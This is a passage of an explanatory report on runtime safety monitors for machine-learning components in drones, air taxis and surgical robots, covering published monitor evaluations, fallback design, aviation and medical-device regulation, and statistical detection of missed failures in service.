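Guerin and colleagues then altered the pictures in five ways to imitate bad conditions and camera defects. The table below gives the results for the high-definition monitor. The fourth column is calculated from the published rates.

| Pictures | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Accepted zones that were unsafe | Gain over a parachute, without monitor | Gain with monitor |
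|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82% | 11% | 10% | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| Changed brightness | 86% | 17% | 17% | 0.396 | 0.541 |
| Fog | 66% | 20% | 32% | 0.327 | 0.426 |
| Motion blur | 94% | 51% | 8% | 0.321 | 0.347 |
| Shifted pixels | 70% | 14% | 19% | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| Pixel trap (a sensor defect) | 86% | 17% | 9% | 0.519 | 0.607 |

In every row, the drone does better with the landing system than with a parachute on the spot, and better still when the monitor is added. This is the best evidence so far that such a system is worth having, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Even on unaltered pictures, about one in ten accepted zones contained a road, a car or a building, and in fog nearly one in three did. These figures cover every zone the monitor assessed, and the highest-ranked ones may be safer than the rest. A zone also counts as unsafe if it contains a single forbidden pixel,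 so some of the unsafe zones may include only the edge of a parked car.

The monitor helps when the network missed something because of low resolution, but it helps little if the network cannot recognise a road in fog at all. The high-definition patch comes from the same camera, so it is just as foggy as the small picture, and it goes through the same network.

Shifted pixels give the clearest case of a monitor that catches more unsafe zones but performs worse overall. Adding the hierarchy raised the share of unsafe zones caught from 70 to 81 per cent, but it also raised the share of safe zones rejected from 14 to 25 per cent. The total gain over a parachute fell from 0.635 to 0.553.

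Several features of the experiment probably make the system look better than it is. The camera looks forward at an angle and doesn't capture the ground directly below, so the experiment used the bottom centre of the image instead. The software assumed that the drone could reach any zone it chose. The tables report the settings that did best on the test pictures. The medical drone flies at 120 metres, more than twice the height at which the training pictures were taken, so it would have to descend before looking for a landing zone or use a network trained for its height.

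Guerin and colleagues conclude that existing monitors are not robust enough for critical systems. They think the success of the simple high-definition check suggests that better information about one small area may improve a monitor more than a more sophisticated estimate of the network's uncertainty.

### Turning operating limits into rules

Knowing when not to use the network at all is a separate problem, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied in flight tests. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor for an air taxi that has to check a landing pad for people before it descends. They used a small drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

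The DLR team separated the limits of the aircraft from the narrower limits of its perception network:

| | Aircraft | Perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

When the drone flies too high, a person covers too few pixels for the network to detect reliably. Speed blurs the image, and a tilted camera changes a person's outline. The drone may fly outside the network's limits, but the system should not rely on the network while it does.

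To make such limits checkable, the team used RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe how to generate the rules automatically. An engineer enters the limits in a modelling tool, the tool exports them as structured text, and a converter writes one rule for each limit. For a site 180 metres above sea level, the height limits become four rules on the altitude signal:

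- Below 200 metres or above 230 metres, report a violation.
- Below 205 metres or above 225 metres, give a warning.

The numbers differ from the original 20 and 50 metres because the aircraft records altitude above sea level, not above the ground. Someone has to match each limit to the right signal by hand and convert millimetres to metres where necessary. A mistake here would make the monitor enforce the wrong limit. Uneven ground would have the same effect. Over a hill 15 metres higher than the take-off site, an aircraft 205 metres above sea level would be only 10 metres above the ground, yet it would trigger neither a violation nor a warning. The software on the test drone avoided this by subtracting the ground height, taken from a terrain map, from the satellite altitude.

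The researchers checked the generated rules on logs from the DLR flights and on simulated Boeing 737 flights in which they deliberately pushed the aircraft past its limits. They did not run the rules live on an aircraft in that study. In the 2025 paper, an RTLola monitor ran live on the drone and checked height, speed and camera angle against limits set for the flights.

Another monitor compared the drone's position with four overlapping geofences and with a tube around the planned route. A timer checked that the drone kept making progress. It reported that the drone took too long to reach one waypoint and never came close enough to another. A check on position alone could have missed these problems.

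### What the test flights found

The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and took 6,993 pictures. The team labelled 587 of them by hand, containing 684 people to find:

| | All flights | Flights within the network's limits |
|---|---|---|
| People that the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Detections that were really people | 74% | 96% |

This is a large improvement for a few simple comparisons that engineers can verify like any other code, but it does not show that the limits are in the right places. The team set them using the available training data and engineering judgement, and several flights were far outside them, with one at 80 metres and two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. No flight was planned at a height between 40 and 80 metres, so we cannot tell from the data whether performance drops at 50 metres or at 70.

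Even inside the limits, the network missed 13 per cent of the people. It processes up to 15 frames a second, and Torens and colleagues point out that a drone can hover over the pad for a few seconds and look many times. Looking again helps only if the network misses a person briefly and then detects them in later frames.

The network's domain has a lower limit of 20 metres above the ground, so the monitor would have to flag the network as unreliable during the last part of every landing. At 2 m/s, this part takes ten seconds, long enough for somebody to walk onto the pad. An air taxi would need a second network trained for low heights, another sensor, or a fence around the pad.

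The team also checked the images, using the four statistics that Dario and colleagues later applied to runway pictures. For the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the amount of edges fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 on flights inside the limits. That statistic alone was enough to detect the tape, but tape over a lens is a severe defect, and other defects may affect none of the four statistics.

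When either monitor rejected an image, the system marked the network's detections as untrustworthy on the video for a person on the ground. The monitors had no connection to the autopilot. In the intended design, a warning light comes on, a counter shows how many images the monitors have rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot decides whether to abort. The network and its monitors shared one computer, which was acceptable for a trial, but Torens and colleagues note that certification would require independent hardware.

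If the network misses a person, the aircraft may land on them. If it reports a person who isn't there, the aircraft goes elsewhere or waits, which is harmless until it runs out of alternatives. An attacker could exploit this by causing false detections at several landing pads at once, leaving aircraft in the air with nowhere to land.

RTLola has also been used on larger aircraft. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) report building an RTLola monitor into electric aircraft designed by the German manufacturer Volocopter, to recognise hazardous situations and system faults. The aircraft's hardware and software changed often, so they put an adapter layer between the monitor and the systems around it, which let the same monitor core run unchanged on recorded logs, in test rigs and in flight.

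Weather remains a gap in monitoring here, as it was for the runway monitor. Even where a sensor can measure rain or cloud, if it failed, the monitor could not confirm that the network was within its limits. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes continuing work at DLR that simulates rain, snow, fog and different daylight, so that engineers can test a network at the edges of its domain before setting its limits.

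### What do aviation authorities ask for?

The most detailed requirements for monitoring come from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Torens and colleagues quote its objectives. An applicant should design the system to check during operation that:

- the inputs are inside the specified limits, in both range and distribution
- the outputs are within the specified performance limits
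- the network's confidence in its outputs is at the specified level.

The system should also warn the user about unsafe conditions early enough to act, and record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards. The first objective requires both of the checks that DLR ran in flight, on operating limits and on image statistics. The third is harder to meet because a network's confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

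If these measures and the evidence from development leave too much risk, EASA expects an additional layer of protection. One such layer blocks the network's output and switches to a conventional backup. Torens and colleagues ask whether the network may be used again afterwards. If one bad input disabled it for the rest of the flight and such inputs were common, the system would rarely be available. ASTM F3269, the runtime-assurance practice for uncrewed aircraft, does not settle this, because it leaves designers to decide when to switch and where to set the thresholds.

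The 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people or works under their supervision, which excludes a drone that has lost its link and picks its own landing place. EASA calls this level "advanced automation". EASA (2026) first proposed guidance for it in June 2026, in a third issue of the concept paper that covers operations with the human user remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August, but EASA (2026) still described the text as a proposed issue at a conference of aviation authorities in September.

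Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

Manufacturers also need an agreed development process. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing one for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324). It is meant to fill the gap DO-178 leaves for software whose behaviour depends on training data. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, still list it as in development. They read it, along with guidance from EASA and its US counterpart, the FAA, as converging on one pattern, in which a learned component acts behind an independently designed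 monitor. They have an interest in that reading because their company sells a system built on this pattern, but EASA's objectives also point towards it.

In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones limit how far a delivery drone can fly, because the pilot or an observer must keep it in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, under which manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet standards the agency has accepted. Industry standards, including their requirements for monitors, would then matter more than they do under individual waivers.

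EASA's September paper lists questions that an authority can ask an applicant in the meantime. One is how the operator will detect degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. Another is whether the human's planned role is realistic in abnormal conditions, since putting a person in the loop "is not enough". For the DLR design, an authority could ask how long a pilot needs to notice the warning light, examine the video and abort a landing, and whether the aircraft is still high enough by then.

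## What does runtime safety require of a surgical robot?

A surgical robot may have its instruments inside a patient when something goes wrong, so it can't pull over like a car or land like a drone. Its safety monitor has to recognise a dangerous movement within a few millimetres, and its fallback has to leave the tissue in a state a surgeon can deal with. The difficulty depends on how much the robot does by itself.

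### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yang et al. (2017), in *Medical robotics*, set out six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | da Vinci, steered from a console |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or restricts a tool that the surgeon moves | Mako, which stops a bone saw at a boundary planned on a CT scan |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a contour the surgeon has drawn |
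| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon has approved it | A few products, by some classifications |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None on sale |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without a doctor | None on sale |

Nearly all products are near the top of this table. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the FDA, the US medical device regulator, cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 86 per cent of them at level 1, the lowest on its scale, and only 6 per cent reached level 3. A surgeon still steers the most widely used system, the da Vinci, which was used in about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026).

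Machine learning has entered the operating room mainly through small, bounded tasks. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose software recognises the surgeon's instruments in the camera image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. If the software follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon briefly loses the view but can pause. A robot that cuts tissue needs a much better monitor, because nobody can undo a wrong cut.

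### The gallbladder experiments

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University, reports the strongest result so far for a learned controller. A da Vinci research robot performed one stage of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. It had to grip the gallbladder, place three clips on its duct and three on its artery, and cut both. The researchers divided this stage into 17 tasks and trained the system on about 17 hours of demonstrations with 34 gallbladders.

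SRT-H has two neural networks. The first takes the camera images and outputs a short instruction in words, either the next task or a correction, such as moving an arm to the left. The second turns the instruction and the images into movements. If a gripper misses the duct, the first network can therefore output an instruction to try again instead of one to move on to the next clip.

The system completed all 17 tasks on all eight test gallbladders without human help. Each run took a little over five minutes and included about six self-corrections on average.

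Eight successes are still weak evidence of reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, they are compatible with a failure in almost one operation in three, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not have to expose the duct and artery or cut the gallbladder away from the liver.

The self-corrections are useful, but they don't replace a safety monitor. The network that triggers them was trained on the same demonstrations as the network it corrects, and both rely on camera images of the same scene. If both mistake the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct, nothing triggers a correction, and the system may clip and cut the wrong duct.

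Later work has moved to living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* attached recording equipment to ordinary hand-held instruments, so collecting training data did not require a robot. After training on 849 demonstrations in living animals, the system removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, with an electric cutting instrument switched on and a human sharing control. With so few animals, the true failure rate could be as high as about 75 per cent by the same 95 per cent standard.

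Training the system on dead tissue first did not change any of its decisions in the live animals. This is only one system, but it is a reason for caution about how far SRT-H's results would carry over to patients. *SurgVIL* (2026) calls collecting enough data a central bottleneck for learned surgery. A shortage of data also affects monitors, because a detector trained on failures would need examples of torn tissue and cut vessels, which nobody can ethically collect from patients on purpose.

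In a less ambitious use of the technique, the robot assists a surgeon who performs the operation. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates several learned controllers on suture following, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon stitches, and concludes that such help is feasible. A monitor for this robot would have to protect the surgeon's hands as well as the patient, since both are within the robot's reach.

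### Limits on force, speed and position

The simplest surgical monitors compare a measurement with a limit, as an ODD monitor does.

Force is the most direct measure of what an instrument does to tissue, but a camera cannot measure it. Newer da Vinci instruments measure the force at the tip with sensors, and the surgeon feels that force through the hand controls, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments*, a copy of an FDA clearance record. A monitor could use the same measurement to stop a learned controller from pulling too hard.

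The limit has to allow for the time the robot needs to react. If tissue behaves like a spring with stiffness *k*, and the instrument pulls on it at speed *v*, the force rises by

extra force = *kvt*

during a reaction time *t*. Suppose the stiffness is 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the instrument moves at 20 mm/s, and the tissue might tear at 2 newtons. A monitor that stops the robot within 50 milliseconds lets the force rise by another 0.5 newtons, so it has to act at 1.5. If the robot relied on a person who took one second to react, the force would rise by 10 newtons, and the tissue would tear long before that person could intervene.

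A single force limit can't suit every task. Lifting a gallbladder out of the way takes a steady pull that would be far too strong for an artery. The monitor therefore has to set the limit according to either what the instrument is holding or which step of the operation is under way.

A position limit keeps the instrument out of a *no-go zone*, such as the area around a nerve. The surgeon marks the zone on a scan before the operation, and the system then performs *registration*, which means finding how the scan lines up with the patient on the table. During the operation, the robot slows or stops the instrument as it approaches the zone. The zone needs a margin:

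margin = registration error + position error + tissue movement + *vt*

For a bone fixed to a tracker, the errors might be 1 mm and 0.5 mm, with no tissue movement. At 20 mm/s, a reaction time of 50 milliseconds adds 1 mm, so the margin is 2.5 mm. In soft tissue, the errors might be 3 mm and 2 mm, and breathing might move the organ by 10 mm, which makes the margin 16 mm at the same speed and reaction time. A margin that wide around the main bile duct would cover much of the area where the surgeon has to place clips. No-go zones therefore work well in knee surgery but much less well in gallbladder surgery.

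The position error can be large even when every motor works properly. Cables move the da Vinci's instruments, and the robot's estimate of where the tips are is imprecise. *SurgVIL* notes that SRT, the predecessor of SRT-H, avoided this problem by learning movements relative to the instrument's current position. That works for a controller with a camera view of its target, but a monitor enforcing a no-go zone taken from a scan needs the tip's position relative to the scan.

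Cameras could update the zone as the tissue moves, but this brings back the problem of checking perception. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) reports a test of MASt3R, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes, on a pair of images from inside a living body. The original network failed to reconstruct both the robot's instrument and the surface of the organ, and the researchers then fine-tuned it for surgical scenes. A monitor that used the original version would have had no reliable measure of the distance between the instrument and the organ.

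### Predicting the effect of a command

A monitor that checks measured force and position against limits detects a problem only once the robot has started to move. It can act sooner if it calculates what a command would do before the motors receive it.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried this on the Raven II, a research robot, in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*. They first showed that malicious software could alter commands and get past the robot's own safety checks. The attacks made the arms jump or halted the robot during an operation.

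Their defence was a mathematical model of the arms and motors that ran alongside the robot. The model estimated the movement each command would cause, and the monitor blocked the command if that movement would be dangerous. For example, if normal commands move the tip by less than 0.1 mm per control cycle and the model predicts a jump of 1 mm, the monitor blocks the command before it reaches the motors. In their experiments, the monitor detected and stopped malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90 per cent.

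A monitor with 90 per cent accuracy is useful against a repeated attack, but that figure combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejected only 1 safe command in 1,000, a robot that issues 1,000 commands a second would have about one false alarm every second, and it would have to respond harmlessly to each one.

This kind of model predicts how the arm will move without predicting how the tissue will respond. It would detect a sudden jump but miss a smooth, slow cut through the wrong duct.

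### Recognising the surgical step

Whether a movement is safe often depends on its purpose. Pulling a needle 3 cm away from the wound is correct when the surgeon is drawing the thread through, but harmful when the needle is still halfway through the tissue. Alemzadeh's group has therefore built monitors that first identify the current step of the operation.

Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-Aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, divided the job between two kinds of network:

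1. A classifier reads the robot's recorded movements and identifies the current *gesture*, a small unit of surgery such as pushing a needle through tissue.
2. The monitor selects an error detector trained for that gesture.
3. The detector judges whether the movement is safe.

The test data came from two robots. One set, from the public JIGSAWS collection, recorded eight surgeons doing practice exercises on a bench with a da Vinci and contained ordinary human errors. The other came from the Raven II, where the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

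| Cause of the unsafe movement | F₁ score | Average reaction-time window |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental or malicious faults | 0.88 | 1,693 ms |
| Human errors | 0.76 | 57 ms |

The F₁ score combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1. At 20 mm/s, an instrument travels 34 mm in 1,693 milliseconds but only about 1 mm in 57. A system designer needs both the score and the timing, because an accurate alarm is of little use if it comes after the needle has gone through a vessel.

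As with other monitors, the score would also be lower in practice if errors were rarer. If a monitor scored 0.88 in a test where a third of the movements were unsafe, only about 13 per cent of its alarms might be correct when 1 in 100 movements is unsafe.

A two-stage monitor can also miss errors because its gesture classifier misidentifies the gesture. Suppose the classifier is right 85 per cent of the time, and the error detector catches 90 per cent of errors when given the right gesture but 50 per cent when given the wrong one. The monitor would then catch 84 per cent of errors overall. Its misses would be concentrated in unusual movements, which are hard to classify and may be the most dangerous.

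*Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh, 2022) addresses the shortage of recorded errors with *Siamese networks*, in which two identical networks each process one movement and the system measures how much the results differ. The monitor learns from pairs of movements, so a small collection yields many training examples. For example, 50 normal and 10 faulty movements give 500 mixed pairs. On two JIGSAWS exercises, stitching and passing a needle through rings, the best versions had F₁ scores of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for single networks.

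These are good scores, but they come from recordings of practice exercises without blood, smoke or living tissue. The definition of an error is also not always clear. In a related study of the same exercises, Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2022) separated badly performed gestures from gestures in an unexpected order. They found that the order partly reflected a surgeon's personal style, so a monitor that enforced the textbook sequence would needlessly interrupt some competent surgeons.

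A monitor can also examine a learned controller's uncertainty. In the 2025 experiments on pulling soft tissue into shape, where the robot could ask for human help, researchers compared two ways of estimating this uncertainty, an ensemble of networks and Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble better predicted whether an attempt would succeed. With the ensemble as its monitor, the system performed 47.5 per cent better than the previous best method when the researchers moved it from simulation to a real robot. That figure covers the controller and the monitor together, so it does not show how much the monitor contributed.

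None of these monitors checks everything that can go wrong. A force limit could catch a hard pull on an artery but not a gentle cut through the wrong duct. A step monitor might detect that a cut comes too early, but not that the robot is cutting the wrong structure. For a robot like SRT-H, the developer would need a separate check that the two clipped structures are the right ones, and for now the most credible option is to have a surgeon confirm them before the first cut.

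### Why stopping can injure the patient

Surgeon-controlled robots already have a simple fallback. The da Vinci locks its instruments in place when a sensor in the console detects that the surgeon's head is not at the viewer. Locking works there because the surgeon chose when to look away, but a monitor's alarm can come at a much worse moment.

Suppose a robot is holding tissue when its monitor raises an alarm, and it freezes. The patient continues to breathe, which moves the tissue by 10 mm. With a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre, a rigid instrument would add up to 2 newtons to the pull with every breath. If the robot instead let the instrument yield like a soft spring with a stiffness of 0.05, the combined stiffness would be

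(0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.04 newtons per millimetre

and breathing would add only 0.4 newtons. A good freeze is therefore an active task. The robot still needs power, a working controller and preferably a force sensor.

Letting go can be more dangerous than holding on, because an instrument may be keeping the liver away from the operating site or pressing on a bleeding vessel. Pulling back is also dangerous if the instrument is attached to something. A curved needle has to leave along the curve by which it entered, and pulling it straight out would tear the tissue.

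When a patient is bleeding, delay does harm even if the robot stays still. At 100 ml a minute, the patient loses 25 ml during the 15 seconds a surgeon might need to take over, and 300 ml if the team needs three minutes to remove the robot and reach the vessel another way. Blood may also cover the camera, which slows the surgeon and can disable any monitor that depends on the image.

The best response depends on the moment:

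| When the alarm comes | Freeze | Retract | Hand over to the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks, holding nothing | Safe | Safe if the path is clear | Safe |
| Holding tissue under tension | Safe briefly, if the instrument can yield | May tear the tissue or drop an organ | Works if the surgeon knows how hard the instrument is pulling |
| Needle halfway through tissue | Usually safe briefly | Only along the needle's own curve | Works if the surgeon can see the needle |
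| Vessel bleeding | Bleeding continues | May remove the pressure on the vessel | Usually best, but urgent |
| Electric cutting under way | Dangerous unless the current stops first | Dangerous unless the current stops first | Too slow as the only response |

The monitor therefore needs information about the state of the operation before it can choose a fallback. A developer can make this easier by dividing the work at points where freezing is safe. For example, a robot that divides the work as SRT-H does could close a clip, move the instrument away, and wait there until the next task has passed a check. Choosing a fallback is harder in the middle of a task, when a clip is half closed or a blade is already cutting.

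### How fast can a surgeon resume control?

Most designs rely on handover to the surgeon as the fallback, but it is often too slow to be the first response. Agler's list of risks includes machine errors that take effect before the user can override them, *automation bias* (the tendency to trust a system over one's own judgement), and a loss of awareness when users have less to do.

The SRT-H experiments could not measure how quickly a surgeon can take over, because no one had to. The largest body of evidence on takeover times comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took longer if they had been looking at something else or holding a device, and less time if they had practised a takeover or the alert included sound or vibration. Surgeons may react faster because they are trained specialists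 watching a magnified picture. However, they also have to understand what the instruments are holding, while a driver may only need to brake.

A surgeon at a console faces an additional delay, because the hand controls have to match the orientation of the instruments before the two can be connected safely. Otherwise, the instruments could twist suddenly inside the patient. While the robot works by itself, the controls may not move with the instruments as they turn. The robot can avoid the delay by moving the controls along with the instruments, if the surgeon keeps hold of the controls or can find them quickly.

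Suppose a robot keeps moving until the surgeon takes over. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to raise an alarm, and the surgeon needs 0.5 seconds to notice it, 2 seconds to understand the situation and 1 second to take control, the takeover takes 3.7 seconds. At 5 mm/s, the instrument would travel 18.5 mm in that time. If the nearest vessel were 5 mm away, the robot could move no faster than about 1.4 mm/s without reaching it, which would be too slow for most surgery.

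The robot therefore needs to make the next few seconds safe automatically, then hand control to the surgeon. It might cut the electric current at once, let the instruments yield, and show the surgeon which instrument is under tension. Tests should measure the whole sequence with surgeons who do not expect the alarm. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* warns that robot models may operate differently and advises surgeons to train on each one.

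### Standards and European law

Three international standards shape how manufacturers design these responses.

ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and reduce the risk. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as monitors, and then warnings and training. The manufacturer also has to check whether each protective measure creates a new risk. For a surgical robot, that means analysing the emergency stop as a possible cause of injury.

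IEC 62304 sorts medical software into classes A, B and C according to the harm its failure could cause, with class C for possible death or serious injury. Developers must assume that the software will fail, even if failure is unlikely, but they may take account of protection outside the software. If an independent force limiter keeps the harm acceptable, the controller may qualify for a lower class with fewer requirements. Developers must then show that the limiter works, much as they must for the monitor in a Simplex design.

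IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment to the general standard for electrical medical devices. In the general standard, *essential performance* means functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. If a robot is holding back an organ, continuing to hold it may be such a function, so a monitor that just cuts the power could violate that standard.

None of the three sets a minimum detection rate for a monitor. The manufacturer has to propose one and defend it.

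In the EU, a surgical robot also has to meet the Medical Device Regulation. One of its classification rules puts treatment devices in the highest-risk class, Class III, if they include a diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule gives closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identifies an artery and decides by itself to cut it could fall under this rule, but one that copies a surgeon's hand movements would not.

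The EU's AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk and requires human oversight, including a way to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024*, the programme of a meeting on surgical autonomy, says that, as a result, robots will have to switch seamlessly between autonomous tasks and the surgeon's control. The Act does not describe a safe state, and a stop button alone may not provide one, as the cases of tension and bleeding show.

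### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, the route to market depends on the device's risk. Surgeon-steered robots usually go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* estimates that FDA review takes about 90 days for 510(k) and 180 to 360 days for premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk autonomous functions. Premarket approval also requires a pivotal clinical trial. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy can move a device from 510(k) to premarket approval.

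SAGES, a US society of surgeons, argued in a 2025 white paper that regulators designed the existing device classes for products with fixed functions, not for instruments that combine hardware with AI. At the highest levels of autonomy, it also becomes unclear who should regulate the robot. Yang et al. point out that it would then be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggest that the robot could need both FDA certification of its design and a licence as a surgeon.

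In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a robotically assisted surgical device. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes the guidance as a 50-page document covering system stability, delays, control of the instruments' motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. Several of these topics matter for monitors because, for example, a position limit is only as reliable as the robot's control of its position.

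Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) explains that the FDA's draft applies to software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft excludes autonomous systems and those steered from outside the operating room, although the FDA notes that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. The boundary between supervised and autonomous systems isn't obvious, since a surgeon also supervises a robot that performs a single task by itself. A manufacturer adding such a task to a steered robot would have good reason to ask the FDA whether the draft still applies.

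Agler's presentation gives some idea of what the FDA might ask for. It lists possible ways to reduce the risks of autonomy: tests with users, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. All of these are offline validation. The list doesn't include a monitor that acts during the operation, even though the first risk Agler names is an error that happens too quickly for the user to stop.

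Devices that adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps and ventilators, are a closer precedent. Agler refers manufacturers to the FDA's separate guidance on closed-loop devices. The international standard for these devices, IEC 60601-1-10, already describes a fallback mode for when automatic control fails. An insulin pump can usually return to a fixed dose, but surgery has no equivalent setting that is safe at every step.

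### Objections and the December workshop

Struck (2026), in *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*, reports that the association, which represents manufacturers, asked the FDA on 23 November to make the draft more risk-based and less prescriptive. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that industry and patient groups also want limits on the cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA documents, and answers about animal testing and simulation.

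The request for consistency is reasonable, because conflicting instructions create extra work without making anyone safer. The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements is weaker. The Raven II experiments showed that altered commands could make a surgical robot jump or halt despite its own checks, and a monitor gives no protection if an attacker can alter it along with the controller. The rabbit study suggests that tests on dead tissue may not reliably predict how a learned controller behaves in a living body. This supports keeping some live-animal tests for autonomous functions, though perhaps not for every change to a steered instrument.

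The FDA held a public workshop on autonomy in robotic medical devices on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to share their experience to help the agency judge the benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the agenda covered terminology, the main technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy for devices still in development. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that participants heard that the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that advances in several fields had accelerated their autonomous capabilities.

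The workshop set no rules. Its agenda still included questions about terminology, so regulators are some way from setting a miss rate for a monitor or a time limit for a handover. The FDA has also asked for views on devices that use generative AI, but Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* stresses that the agency's paper is for discussion only and proposes no policy.

The guidance for steered robots will probably come first. MedTech Dive's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) lists finishing it among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime. Another US agency is funding robots that the surgical draft leaves out. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, which funds health research, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous systems, including robots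 that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

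## How do makers and regulators find failures that on-board monitors miss?

When a safety monitor misses a failure, it raises no alarm, and the machine's log may look normal. Makers and regulators therefore have to find such failures mainly by comparing data from machines in service with predictions from offline validation.

### What offline validation assumes

An estimate of how often failures go undetected depends on how much time the machine spends in each kind of condition, how often the network fails there, and what share of those failures the monitor misses:

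rate of undetected failures = Σ (share of time × network failures per hour × share missed)

Suppose developers expect a car to drive in clear air 99 per cent of the time and in fog 1 per cent of the time. In clear air, the network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 5 per cent of the failures. In fog, the network fails once in 50 hours and the monitor misses 25 per cent. Overall, there is about one undetected failure in 10,000 hours, and half of the undetected failures happen in fog. If the cars actually spend 5 per cent of their time in fog, the rate triples to about three in 10,000 hours, even though the network and the monitor perform as they did in tests.

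Service data can contradict each part of such an estimate:

| Assumption before release | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fog on 1 per cent of trips | Weather records for the trips actually made |
| One network failure in 1,000 hours | More near misses or human takeovers than predicted |
| The monitor misses 5 per cent of failures | A larger share of confirmed failures with no alarm beforehand |
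| A surgeon takes over within four seconds | Recorded takeover times |

Weather is easy to check. The monitor's miss rate is much harder, because somebody has to find the missed failures first.

### What fleet size makes visible

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 30,000 hours a day. At one undetected failure in 10,000 hours, it should have three a day. If failures are independent, the number in a day follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the chance of *k* failures when the average is *m* is

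P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) *m*ᵏ / *k*!

If failures average three a day, nine or more would occur on only about one day in 260, so nine in a day is strong evidence that the estimate is wrong. An analyst who checks every day for a year should still expect one or two such days by chance. The following week's count would show whether the nine failures were due to chance, because a tripled rate would produce about 63 failures in a week instead of 21.

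Smaller fleets take far longer to produce the same evidence:

| Fleet | Hours a day | Expected undetected failures | Time until three are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
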